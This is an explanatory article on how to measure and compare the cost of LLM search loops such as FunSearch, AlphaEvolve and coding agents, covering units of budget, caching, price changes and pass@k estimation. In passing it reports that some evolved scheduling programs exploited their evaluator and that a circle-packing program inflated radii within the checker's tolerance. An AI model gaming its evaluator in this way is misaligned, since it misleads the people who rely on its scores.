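# Budgets for LLM search loops: spending caps, parallel attempts and stopping rules in fair comparisons

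## What is an LLM search loop, and why does its budget matter?

A search loop is a procedure that repeatedly asks a large language model (LLM) for a candidate solution to a problem, scores the candidate, and uses or keeps the result. Researchers use such loops to find mathematical constructions, write faster algorithms and repair software. An LLM often gives a different answer when asked again, and some answers are much better than others, so asking many times and keeping the best usually works better than asking once. It can also cost dozens of times more. Readers therefore need to know what each loop cost before they can judge a claim that one outperformed another.

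### Circle packing, one step at a time

Search loops suit problems whose solutions are easy to check and hard to find. A common test case is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may differ in size. A packing is then a list of 78 numbers: two coordinates and a radius for each circle. A short program can check it. Every circle must lie inside the square, and for each of the 325 pairs of circles the centres must be at least as far apart as the two radii together:

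$$\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert \ \ge\ r_i+r_j,$$

where $c_i$ is the centre of circle $i$, $r_i$ is its radius, and the bars stand for the distance between two points.

If the packing passes, the program adds up the radii to get the score. Finding a good packing is much harder, because many mediocre arrangements can't be improved by any small adjustment. The best scores are very close. According to FICO, a company that sells optimisation software, the record was 2.634 until AlphaEvolve, a search loop built by Google DeepMind, reached 2.63586275. FICO's conventional solver then found 2.63591551.

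*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes a small loop of this kind. The loop worked on twelve packing problems at once, with between 26 and 114 circles, and started from a simple human-supplied solver. Each prompt contained the problem description, the full code of the best solver so far, a scoreboard, and the last twelve ideas with their outcomes. The model replied with one new idea and a complete replacement program. The loop ran that program for up to 120 seconds on each problem, and an independent checker verified the packings and recomputed the sums. If the total over all twelve problems rose, the new program replaced the previous best; otherwise, the loop discarded it. Either way, the idea and its score were added to the history for the next prompt. Sander allowed at most 40 rounds and $30 in model fees. The loop stopped at $27.72 because another round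 at the latest price would have exceeded the spending limit.

Papers use the vocabulary of search loops loosely. Here, a *run* is one independent execution of the loop, from the first call to the stop. An *iteration* is one propose-and-score step within a run, a *proposal* is the candidate solution that the step produces, and the *evaluator* is the program, test suite or judge that scores it. The *budget* is the total spending allowed, and a *cap* is the limit at which a run or a set of runs is cut off. With a single run, as in Sander's experiment, the budget and the cap are the same. Sander's $30 could also have paid for ten runs capped at $3 each. That choice trades *depth*, the number of iterations or tokens given to each run, for *width*, the number of independent runs.

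### The same loop in three forms

Evolutionary search is the oldest of the three forms here. The loop shows the model earlier candidates, chosen partly by score, and asks for improved versions. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which puts two earlier programs into each prompt, in order of score, and has the model write the next in the series. The evaluator runs the new program, and a database stores it if it works. The database keeps several separate populations, called islands, and periodically replaces the programs on the worst half of the islands with copies of good programs from the rest. FunSearch needed about a million samples from its model to obtain the published results.

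AlphaEvolve follows the same cycle with stronger models and whole code files. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a component that assembles the prompt, models that write programs, evaluators that score them, and a database that selects material for later prompts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that thousands of samples suffice. One reason may be that a proposal there is usually itself a search program, with a fixed time (100 seconds, say) to find the best construction it can. A single slow model call can therefore start millions of quick trials on an ordinary processor. Those trials also use compute, which a count of model calls leaves out.

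*OpenEvolve* (2025), an open-source version of the system, started with a program that set the circles in two rings around a central one and scored about 1.87. A hexagonal layout reached 2.18 by generation 10, and a layout in staggered rows reached 2.32 by generation 100. The final program instead passed the centres and radii to a standard numerical optimiser and scored 2.634. During the second phase, the developer had changed the prompt to suggest optimisation techniques, so some of that last gain may be due to human intervention, which a count of generations doesn't include.

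*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) passed AlphaEvolve's score on this task with only 150 evaluated programs. Its loop compares each new program with those already stored. If two look too similar, a second model judges whether the new one is really different, and the loop can reject it before evaluation. A proposal may therefore take several model calls, so 150 evaluations can involve many more than 150 calls.

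If the prompt contained nothing from earlier attempts, any of these systems would reduce to *plain sampling*, which draws independent candidates from the task description alone and keeps the best one. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* that plain sampling is often competitive at equal cost.

A coding agent goes through the same cycle without a fixed schedule. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that inspects and edits files in a working environment, runs a compiler or a test suite, and revises the code based on the results. On the circle task, it might write a solver, run the checker, find that two circles overlap, correct the code and submit again. The model decides how often to test and when to finish, so one session may contain three attempts and the next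 thirty. The price of a step also varies. The agents in *AgenticEvolve* (2026) keep a conversation going throughout the search, and each call to the model resends that growing conversation and is charged for it as input. A single iteration can also include an entire coding-agent session, as in *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), where each iteration takes roughly 40 to 60 minutes.

A web-search agent sends a query, reads the results, and then either searches again or answers. If the search provider charges for each query, the bill covers both the searches and the tokens (the word fragments by which model providers charge) that the model reads and writes. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) tested a simplified case on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agents queried a Wikipedia index, and an agent succeeded if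 it retrieved every document on a list of correct ones. With one of the two models tested, shorter prompts and better-chosen examples cut the running cost by 53% at similar accuracy.

That list of correct documents exists only because HotPotQA is a benchmark. In ordinary use, a web-search agent has no equivalent of the circle checker, so ten attempts give it ten answers and no sure way to pick the right one. Ellis and Castro (2026), in *Don't gamble, GAMBLe*, treat picking the right answer as a separate problem. They say that more samples directly improve performance only where an automatic check can identify the good ones.

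### Why the best-so-far curve never falls

Results from search loops usually appear as a *best-so-far curve*, which plots the highest score reached against what has been spent. If $s_i$ is the score of proposal $i$, the height of the curve after $t$ proposals is

$$s_t^* = \max_{i\le t} s_i, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad s_{t+1}^*=\max(s_t^*,\,s_{t+1})\ \ge\ s_t^*.$$

A bad proposal leaves the curve flat, and nothing can lower it. In Sander's log, the total over the twelve problems was 59.39 for the starting solver, 59.49 after $1.19, 59.96 after $4.96 and 59.98 after $22.30. The next program cost $2.70 and scored only 59.97, so the curve stayed at 59.98. The same is true across runs, since the best of eleven runs cannot be worse than the best of the first ten. Spending more therefore never makes a loop look worse, even if the model produces only bad proposals.

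The guarantee applies only to the evaluator's score, which may differ from real quality, and only to continuing a run that has already begun. A new run with twice the money can still end with a lower score by bad luck. Ellis and Castro prove that, under mild conditions, the best score alone does not determine the odds of further improvement. Two runs may both have a best score of 2.32 on the circles problem while their prompts contain different histories, and one may be much more likely to improve.

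Comparisons therefore favor whoever spends more. A higher score may simply reflect higher spending, as *FrugalEvo* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out. Its loop scored 2.635996 on the circle-packing problem for $1.68, matching or beating multi-agent systems that cost about $50 on average. Higher spending can't explain that result, but if the $50 systems had scored slightly higher, nobody could have said whether the method or the money was responsible. The last digits of the score need some caution because the winning program enlarged the radii slightly, within the error that its evaluator tolerated, whereas Sander's checker tolerated none.

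Where the curve starts also matters. OpenEvolve's first program scored 1.87 on the 26 circles and the one in *FrugalEvo* scored 0.96, so the same number of iterations does not represent the same amount of work. Sander's paper reports ten new packing records for $28, but its table shows that the starting solver had already beaten all ten previous records before any call to the model. The $27.72 paid for the improvement from 59.39 to 59.98, about 1%.

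### How cost entered the evaluation of agents

Until 2024, papers on language-model agents mostly reported accuracy but not cost. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues argued against this with an experiment on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. Each problem came with a few example tests that an agent could run, and a further set of tests determined whether the final program was correct. They re-ran three elaborate agents whose code was public: LDB, which debugs a program by following its execution; LATS, which explores a tree of alternative solutions; and Reflexion, which makes the model write down what went wrong before it tries again.

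They compared these with three baselines of their own. "Retry" calls the same model up to five times and stops as soon as a program passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones after each failure. The figures are means over five runs, and the costs are for the whole benchmark.

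| Agent | Accuracy (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0 | 134.50 |
| LDB, GPT-4 | 93.3 | 6.36 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8 | 3.90 |
| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0 | 2.51 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2 | 2.45 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6 | 1.93 |
| LDB, GPT-3.5 | 80.2 | 0.63 |
| Escalation | 85.0 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 73.9 | 0.05 |

Warming and the best version of LDB scored about the same. Over five runs, warming ranged from 92.1% to 93.9% and LDB from 92.1% to 94.5%, but this version of LDB cost about two and a half times as much. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and on average scored lower than GPT-4 alone. Escalation scored higher than the GPT-3.5 version of LDB at less than half the cost. It still scored lower than GPT-4 alone, because a cheap model's program sometimes passed the example tests and then failed the final ones.

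Kapoor and colleagues argue that when an agent can test its own answers, accuracy keeps rising with the number of attempts, with no apparent limit. They cite AlphaCode, an earlier system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from near 0% to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million. A ranking by accuracy alone therefore favors whoever pays for the most attempts. They conclude that evaluations must control for cost even if the only aim is to find better designs, since accuracy can rise through "scientifically meaningless methods such as retrying".

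That phrase is too strong from a buyer's point of view. If the tests are sound, a correct program found on the fifth attempt is worth as much as one found on the first. The argument does hold for credit, because planning, reflection and debugging had been praised for gains that a few extra calls could also produce. It does not prove these techniques useless. GPT-4 alone already solved nine in ten HumanEval problems, and Kapoor and colleagues allow that elaborate designs might help on harder tasks. The models and prices in the table are long out of date, but the practice of reporting accuracy and cost together lasted, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard later applied it across many benchmarks.

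### Three choices in every comparison

Anyone who compares two search loops has to decide which unit to measure the budget in, how to divide the budget between runs, and when to stop. Many papers leave at least one of these choices unstated.

The budget's unit often depends on the field. Gideoni and colleagues counted dollars when they searched for mathematical bounds, evaluations when they designed agents, and hours in machine-learning competitions. Converting one unit into another is unreliable. In their experiments, $20 bought ShinkaEvolve 500 to 800 generations, or 25 to 40 per dollar, whereas the original circle-packing run got about 12.5 per dollar. The choice of unit can also change which setup wins. When Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve with 20 parallel threads, it beat a known bound much sooner than with 2, but it needed more model calls in total and so cost more.

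How a budget is divided between runs matters more when the runs differ more, and they can differ enormously. Only 4 of 140 FunSearch experiments found the record solution to one combinatorics problem, so a team that did only one run would most likely have reported a failure. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) reports a similar case for the 26 circles. Programs that placed the circles by hand-written rules never exceeded about 0.89 of the reference score, and the decisive step was to call a numerical optimiser. One run took that step at generation 13, while another kept writing layouts by hand for 437 generations.

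A search loop can stop when it reaches a spending cap or a set number of iterations, when a rule detects a plateau, or when the agent decides it has finished. Comparing runs that end at different costs requires a rule. Chen and colleagues extend the curve of a run that ends early as a flat line up to the budget, and discard whatever a run achieves beyond it. An agent that stops with half its budget unspent therefore gets no second attempt with the rest. Where the cap is set can also decide the ranking. *AgenticEvolve* compares its full method with a cheaper version that skips the analysis of experiments. In one comparison, the full method starts behind and catches up only after spending about as much as a complete run of the cheaper version, or more, depending on the model, so the cheaper version would have won under a lower cap.

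## Should the budget be counted in dollars, tokens, calls or hours?

Of these units, only dollars can cover everything a run consumes, because model calls, search queries and processor time all have a price. Prices change, however, and one OpenAI model became 80% cheaper within five weeks in the summer of 2026. Tokens, calls and hours do not depend on prices, but each leaves out part of the spending.

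### The bill for one run

Model providers usually charge three different prices for tokens. New input costs the full input price. Input that repeats the start of an earlier request costs much less, because the provider has kept the results of processing it in a *cache*. Output costs the most, often five times as much as new input, and includes any reasoning the model does before it answers. A run of $n$ calls therefore costs

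$$C=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(p_{\text{new}}\,u_j+p_{\text{cached}}\,h_j+p_{\text{out}}\,o_j\bigr)+\sum_{k}f_k\,m_k+E.$$

Here call $j$ has $u_j$ new input tokens, $h_j$ cached input tokens and $o_j$ output tokens, and each $p$ is a price per token. The run uses tool $k$ a total of $m_k$ times, at a fee of $f_k$ per use. The last term, $E$, is the cost of running the evaluator, usually machine-hours times an hourly rate.

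Take a coding agent that makes 50 calls and resends its whole conversation each time, with 2,000 new tokens added before every call. The first call sends 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 100,000. The total input is

$$2{,}000\times(1+2+\dots+50)=2{,}000\times\frac{50\times 51}{2}=2{,}550{,}000\ \text{tokens}.$$

At an illustrative $3 per million, that is $7.65. But only 100,000 of those tokens are new. If the provider charges a tenth of the price for the other 2.45 million, the input costs $0.30 plus $0.735, or about $1.04. (This ignores the fee that some providers charge for writing to the cache.)

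Caching lowers the bill, but the bill still grows faster than the number of calls. Doubling the length of the conversation to 100 calls roughly quadruples the input, to 10.1 million tokens, which would cost $3.57 with caching. Two runs of 50 calls would cost $2.07. The cost of a 100-call budget therefore depends on how the calls are divided between runs.

Output tokens and tests can matter as much to the bill. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 tokens in each of its fifty calls, which adds $0.75 at $15 per million tokens. If every call also leads to a test as long as Sander's, with up to 120 seconds on each of twelve problems, the tests take up to 20 hours of processor time, or $1.00 at five cents an hour. The run could then cost about $2.79, and more than a third of that would be processor time, which a token count leaves out.

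The discount for cached input also differs between providers. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists prices for two leading models released in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Both cost $10 per million new input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but a million cached tokens cost $1 with Astra and $0.25 with Fable. The 50-call conversation, with its 50,000 output tokens, would cost $5.95 on Astra and $4.11 on Fable. A rival method that resends nothing and costs $5 on either model would therefore be cheaper than the conversation on Astra but more expensive on Fable, even though both models charge the same for new input and output.

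### Adding tool fees to tokens

Daruki, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling*, argue that web-search agents are harder to compare fairly because both tokens and tool calls cost money. They also note that parallel attempts repeat the tool calls. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, combined the two in a *unified cost*, which adds the token bill at the provider's prices to each tool's fee multiplied by the number of times it is used. They charged a flat $0.001 for every search and page visit, an average from their own experiments.

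One of their agents made about 87 searches and 14 page visits per question on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent web browsing. Tool fees were roughly 10 cents of the $1.10 total. At one cent per use, they would have about equaled the token bill, so the fee per use is worth stating next to the result. The fee also understates the cost of a tool call, because the tokens the model reads from the search results are billed separately.

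Liu and colleagues set the budget in tool calls and calculated the cost afterwards. They give three reasons: the number of calls limits how much outside information an agent can gather, earlier work had set budgets the same way, and it is often impractical to fix an accurate token budget in advance for a task with many steps. The drawback is that the allowance is a poor guide to spending. A standard agent that could use each tool 100 times made only about 14 searches per question, so two agents with the same allowance may spend very different amounts.

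Their work also directly tests how caching affects the choice of unit. The agent normally deleted old tool results from its conversation, and a variant kept them. The variant processed about 1.32 million tokens per question instead of 0.78 million, an increase of 68%. Nearly all of the extra tokens were cached, so the cost rose only from $1.10 to $1.20, and accuracy was almost the same (24.3% against 24.6%). The variant would therefore have been at a severe disadvantage under a token cap but only a slight one under a dollar cap.

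### What a proposal costs

Papers on evolutionary search usually count their budgets in proposals. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, IBM Research, 2026) measured how much compute a proposal takes, using the logs of 600 runs with gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The runs used the evolutionary methods OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve, which is adaptive, and EvoX, which also evolves its rule for choosing earlier programs.

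Each method was run on five tasks. Two were mathematical: circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, which asks how to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. The other three involved computer systems. In Cloudcast, programs plan how to broadcast data at the lowest transfer cost; in PRISM, they schedule work for servers that run language models; and in the last task, they schedule transactions. Each method had 40 runs of 200 iterations per task. The baseline was plain sampling, with 8,000 draws per task.

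The logs recorded the token counts of every model call and when each program was scored, so Oved and colleagues could redraw every best-so-far curve against tokens without rerunning anything. For a budget of $B$ tokens, they divided $B$ equally among $k$ runs, read each run's curve at $B/k$ and kept the best score. They averaged this best score over every choice of $k$ runs from the 40, then used the value of $k$ with the highest average. Plain sampling received as many draws as fit within $B$ tokens.

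OpenEvolve used an average of 23,000 tokens per proposal, EvoX 27,000 and AdaEvolve 34,000. Tokens per proposal ranged from 16,000 to 39,000 across the 15 combinations of method and task. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve used 1.9 times as many tokens per proposal as OpenEvolve, so giving both the same number of proposals would have given AdaEvolve almost twice the compute.

An independent sample used only 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, about a sixth as many as a proposal. The difference comes mainly from the earlier programs in an evolutionary prompt, which take up more space as the run proceeds. Retries and the extra calls that some methods make to guide the search also add tokens, and bring the average to between 1.3 and 1.8 calls per proposal, depending on the method.

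The table shows the best score from evolution divided by the best score from plain sampling, as a range over the three methods. Evolution did better where the ratio is above 1. The team had first removed the scheduling programs that exploited the evaluator.

| Task | Tokens per proposal ÷ tokens per sample | Equal proposals | Equal calls | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 6.0 | 1.31–1.33 | 1.29–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
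| Cloudcast | 5.8 | 1.02–1.06 | 1.01–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transactions | 7.2 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean of all 15 pairs | 5.7 | 1.085 | 1.083 | 1.069 |

When evolution and plain sampling used the same number of tokens, evolution's lead was at most 5% in 12 of the 15 pairs and 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. Plain sampling was slightly ahead with OpenEvolve on Cloudcast, but the uncertainty is too large to tell which was better.

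Oved and colleagues conclude that the margin in favour of evolution is "often an accounting artifact", but their table supports a weaker claim. Changing the unit gave sampling about six times as many attempts, yet evolution's average advantage only fell from 8.5% to 6.9%, and 11 of the 15 pairs were already within 5% at equal proposals. The extra attempts made little difference because sampling had nearly stopped improving. The last doubling of the number of samples did not improve its best score on circle packing and raised it by 3.6% on Cloudcast, the largest gain among the five problems.

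A 5% gap can also be large on some tasks. With 26 circles, a score 4% below the record would be roughly 2.53, far outside the narrow range of the best published results. That gap would matter to someone seeking a new record, and further sampling showed no sign of closing it.

The comparison favours sampling because its budgets stop when the pool of samples runs out, at 28 to 48 million tokens depending on the task. A complete set of 40 evolutionary runs used 194 million tokens on average, so the comparison covers only about a fifth of the evolutionary data, and the evolutionary curves were still rising at the cut-off. Evolution's margins over sampling are therefore probably higher at larger budgets. Choosing the best $k$ after seeing the results creates a smaller bias that favours evolution.

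The result also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution's advantage at equal tokens was similar to before, at 1% to 7% on circle packing and 17% to 26% on the Heilbronn problem. With gemini-2.5-flash, evolution led by an average of 30% on the three systems tasks. Counting the budget in tokens instead of proposals reduced that average only from 31% to 30%. On Cloudcast, where evolution had barely led with gpt-5-mini, it led by 53% to 59%. All three models are small and more than a year old, so the advantage may differ in size with current models.

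Counting calls solves very little, because calls vary widely in size. The average call ranged from 12,400 to 28,100 tokens across combinations, and a call in an evolutionary run used 3.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens as a sampling call. In the 50-call conversation, the last call sends 50 times as much text as the first, but each counts as one call.

### Why tokens are not all equal

Oved and colleagues added input and output tokens together and suggest that readers multiply the totals by the current price. But no single price applies, because input tokens cost less than output tokens. Evolutionary proposals contain long prompts, while samples contain relatively more output. Reasoning alone makes up 24% to 47% of the tokens in samples, compared with 5% to 24% in proposals.

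Suppose a proposal uses 22,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, while a sample uses 1,000 and 4,000. The proposal then uses 5.4 times as many tokens. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, it costs 14.1 cents and the sample 6.3 cents, a ratio of only 2.2, which caching would reduce further. A fixed dollar budget would then buy about twice as many samples as proposals, instead of the five or six times as many that a fixed token budget would allow. The result at equal dollars would probably lie between the equal-proposal and equal-token columns of the table.

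Tokens from different models are even harder to compare. According to Woolf, a million output tokens in late September 2026 cost $0.50 from OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna and $50 from Claude Fable 5.1. Giving each model a million tokens would hardly be fair, so tests of several small models against one frontier model give each side the same dollar budget.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed around 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed around 5 million to get the same score in December. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold but the cost only about threefold, because each token from the newer model was more expensive.

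### How fast prices moved in 2026

Dollars have the opposite weakness. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna in late June 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. On July 30 it cut the prices to $0.20 and $1.20, and the price of cached input fell in proportion. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI attributed the cut to a more efficient way of running its models. A run that cost $30 in June would have cost $6 in August with every call unchanged. Luna's successor was released in September at $0.10 and $0.50.

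Longer records suggest a slower decline in prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates from 2020 to 2026 data that prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, which are falls of about 47% and 36% a year. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls faster, because newer, smaller models catch up with older, larger ones. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that this cost falls by a factor of five to ten per year.

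The price customers pay depends on both trends. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports figures from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 by September, a drop of 41%. The drop came partly from price cuts and partly from customers switching to cheaper models, so it can't be used to adjust the cost of an old experiment.

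Prices can also rise. *OpenRouter in November 2026* (overfeed.news, 2026) counted 252 price changes that month among the 374 paid models on OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many providers. Of these changes, 129 were cuts and 123 were increases, and the median change was 24%. Most models did not change price. Prices may therefore be the same or very different in two experiments run a few weeks apart, and readers can tell only if each paper gives the prices and the date.

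If the logs contain the three token counts, anyone can price both methods from the same list, whatever each team paid. Economists use constant prices in the same way to adjust for inflation.

### Hours, and a search with two budgets

A limit in hours suits someone with a deadline, but as a measure of resources it favors whoever has more machines, since twenty parallel runs can take the same time as one. Paying more can also make a single model faster. A July 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, describes a Fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. A loop that spends all its time waiting for the model could use up to 2.5 times as many tokens per hour, and so cost up to five times as much under the same time limit.

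A budget in GPU-hours, the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours each one runs, gives no advantage to a method for using more GPUs in parallel. GPU-hours are a sensible unit when the evaluator runs mostly on GPUs, but the count depends on the type of GPU and leaves out calls to an outside model.

*LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which model calls and testing were both expensive. The system, LLMZero, looks for good settings for training a language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its answers. Testing each proposed set of settings takes hours of training on dozens of GPUs. LLMZero follows a fixed procedure and calls a language model at set points. The team compared it with a more autonomous agent that planned its own work and kept its full conversation throughout. Over four tasks, LLMZero's model calls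 cost $48 and the agent's cost $3,545, 73 times as much.

Fang and colleagues describe this as a comparison at a matched compute budget, but LLMZero used far more GPU time than the agent. The cost of model calls limited the agent to six to nine training runs per task, which used 488 to 709 GPU-hours, while LLMZero used 4,159 to 10,013. The team estimates that matching LLMZero's GPU time would have cost the agent more than $10,000 per task in model calls.

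The total cost depends on the price of a GPU-hour. At an illustrative price of $1, the agent cost about $1,100 to $1,900 per task and LLMZero about $4,200 to $10,000. LLMZero cost more overall, even though it spent far less on model calls.

When the team matched the number of iterations by counting only LLMZero's first eight, LLMZero still scored higher than the agent on all four tasks, by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points. But LLMZero's 16 iterations averaged at least 260 GPU-hours each, compared with at most about 118 for the agent's. Fang and colleagues reply that the agent's scores had begun to level off by the end, so more GPU time might not have helped it much. That is plausible, but it remains a guess without a longer run. The experiment shows that LLMZero needs far fewer paid model tokens, but not which system gives better results for the same total cost.

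### Which unit for which question

| Question | Unit | What to state with it |
|---|---|---|
| What will this result cost a user? | Dollars, including tools and evaluator | Price list and date |
| Which method makes better use of the same model? | Tokens, weighted by one price list | New input, cached input and output separately |
| Which model should run the search? | Dollars | Price list and date |
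| Which method needs the fewest expensive tests? | Evaluations | Cost of one test, and of the model calls |
| Which method finishes first? | Hours | Number of machines and speed of service |

When two methods use the same model, weighted tokens are a better measure than a raw total because a cached token takes far fewer resources than an output token. However, the weights are still one provider's prices. If only one method resends long conversations, the calculation is worth repeating with cached input at a tenth and at a fortieth of the uncached input price. If the ranking changes, it depends on the discount as much as on the method.

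Calls are seldom the best unit for the whole budget, but they are useful for limiting web searches and wherever a provider restricts the number of requests.

A log should still record all of these quantities, because a total in one unit can't be converted into the others afterwards. For each model call, one line is enough to record the model's name, the time, the three token counts and any tool fee. For each proposal, the log should also record how long its evaluation took and on what hardware. Oved and colleagues could correct 600 finished runs because their logs already held most of this information.

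A later reader can use such a log to cut a run off at a smaller budget, but not to extend it. If prices fall by 80%, a run that stopped at its $30 cap would cost only $6, and there is no record of what it would have achieved with the remaining $24.

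## What does running several independent attempts buy?

Researchers can use the logs of ten runs to work out what two or five runs would have achieved, so the value of extra runs is one of the easier things to measure about a search loop. The calculation depends on whether runs are scored as pass or fail or, as in circle packing, on a graded scale.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each run solves a task with probability $p$ and no run affects another. One run fails with probability $1-p$, and all $k$ runs fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The probability that at least one succeeds is called *pass@k*:

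$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each run succeeds with probability $p=0.2$, pass@k is 20% for one run, 49% for three and 89% for ten. Each run removes a fifth of the remaining chance of failure, so the second run adds 16 percentage points and the tenth adds fewer than 3.

In practice, nobody knows $p$. Suppose two out of ten runs succeeded. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the formula gives 0.488 for three runs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used a better estimate when they introduced Codex, an early coding model. Their method counts groups of runs. Ten runs contain 120 different groups of three, and 56 of those groups contain only failures. With $n$ runs and $c$ successes, the estimate is

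$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \;=\; 1-\frac{\binom{8}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}} \;=\; 1-\frac{56}{120}\;\approx\; 0.533.$$

Chen and colleagues prove that this estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. The simpler calculation is too low on average, even though its result here, 0.488, would be exactly right if the true probability were 0.2. With that probability, another ten runs could easily produce no successes, or four. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the group-counting estimate gives 0.488 and the simpler one only 0.451. The simpler one is too low because it in effect draws runs from the pool with replacement, so it can count the same failure twice in one group.

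The simpler formula's bias shrinks as the number of runs grows, so a team can seem to have a better method just because it did more runs. The unbiased estimate avoids this but needs at least $k$ runs per problem. The Codex team used 200 runs per problem for values of $k$ up to 100.

Both formulas also require independent runs, so for an evolutionary search $k$ has to count whole runs, not iterations.

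### Why an average success rate is not enough

Suppose two methods each solve half of a benchmark's tasks on average. The first always solves the same half, while the second has a 50% chance on every task. After five attempts, the first is still at 50%, but the second has reached $1-0.5^5$, or 97%.

Most benchmarks lie between these extremes. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that when problems differ in difficulty, the real success curve always lies below the one calculated from the average success rate. The gap can be large. Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. If it had had a 28.8% chance on every problem, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them.

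A ranking based on one attempt can reverse when the budget allows more. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an invented example with three problems. One method solves them with probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. With one attempt per problem, the first method solves 53% of the problems on average and the second solves 13%. With 20 attempts, the second solves 84% and the first only 67%, because the first still almost never solves its hardest problem.

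With real agents too, the ranking can change with the number of attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compared a tool-using agent before and after reinforcement learning. In one category of tasks, the original model was slightly ahead with one attempt, scoring 36.3% to the trained model's 33.5%. The trained model took the lead near four attempts, and with 64 it led by 81% to 77%.

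Whether two models' pass@k curves cross can depend on how many tokens each attempt may use. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compared a small model with its trained version on the same 1,000 prompts, using three limits on answer length. The curves did not cross with 8,000 tokens. They seemed to cross with 16,000, but this could have been chance. There was good statistical evidence of a crossing only with 32,000. Pass@k results should therefore be reported with the token limit per attempt.

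### Up to ten thousand attempts

The best-known measurements of such curves come from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. They ran up to 10,000 attempts per problem in mathematics and programming, and measured *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. Coverage often rose by a similar amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, where each attempt was a whole agent session. The best published single-attempt result at the time was 43%.

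Running several attempts could also save money. Five attempts per bug with the cheap open model solved 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, at 2024 prices.

The average success rate rises slowly and steadily with more attempts, which was puzzling because the pass@k formula implies that the chance of failure on a single problem falls exponentially. At that rate, a few dozen attempts should solve most problems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that single problems do behave this way. The average failure rate falls more slowly because a few very hard problems remain unsolved long after the easy ones are solved.

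A simple case makes the effect visible. Let the success probabilities of the tasks be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of tasks still unsolved after $k$ attempts is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp=\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

If the chance of solving a task in one attempt is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, ten independent attempts per task leave about 9% of tasks unsolved, and 100 attempts leave about 1%. If every task had a 50% chance instead, ten attempts would leave only about 0.1% unsolved.

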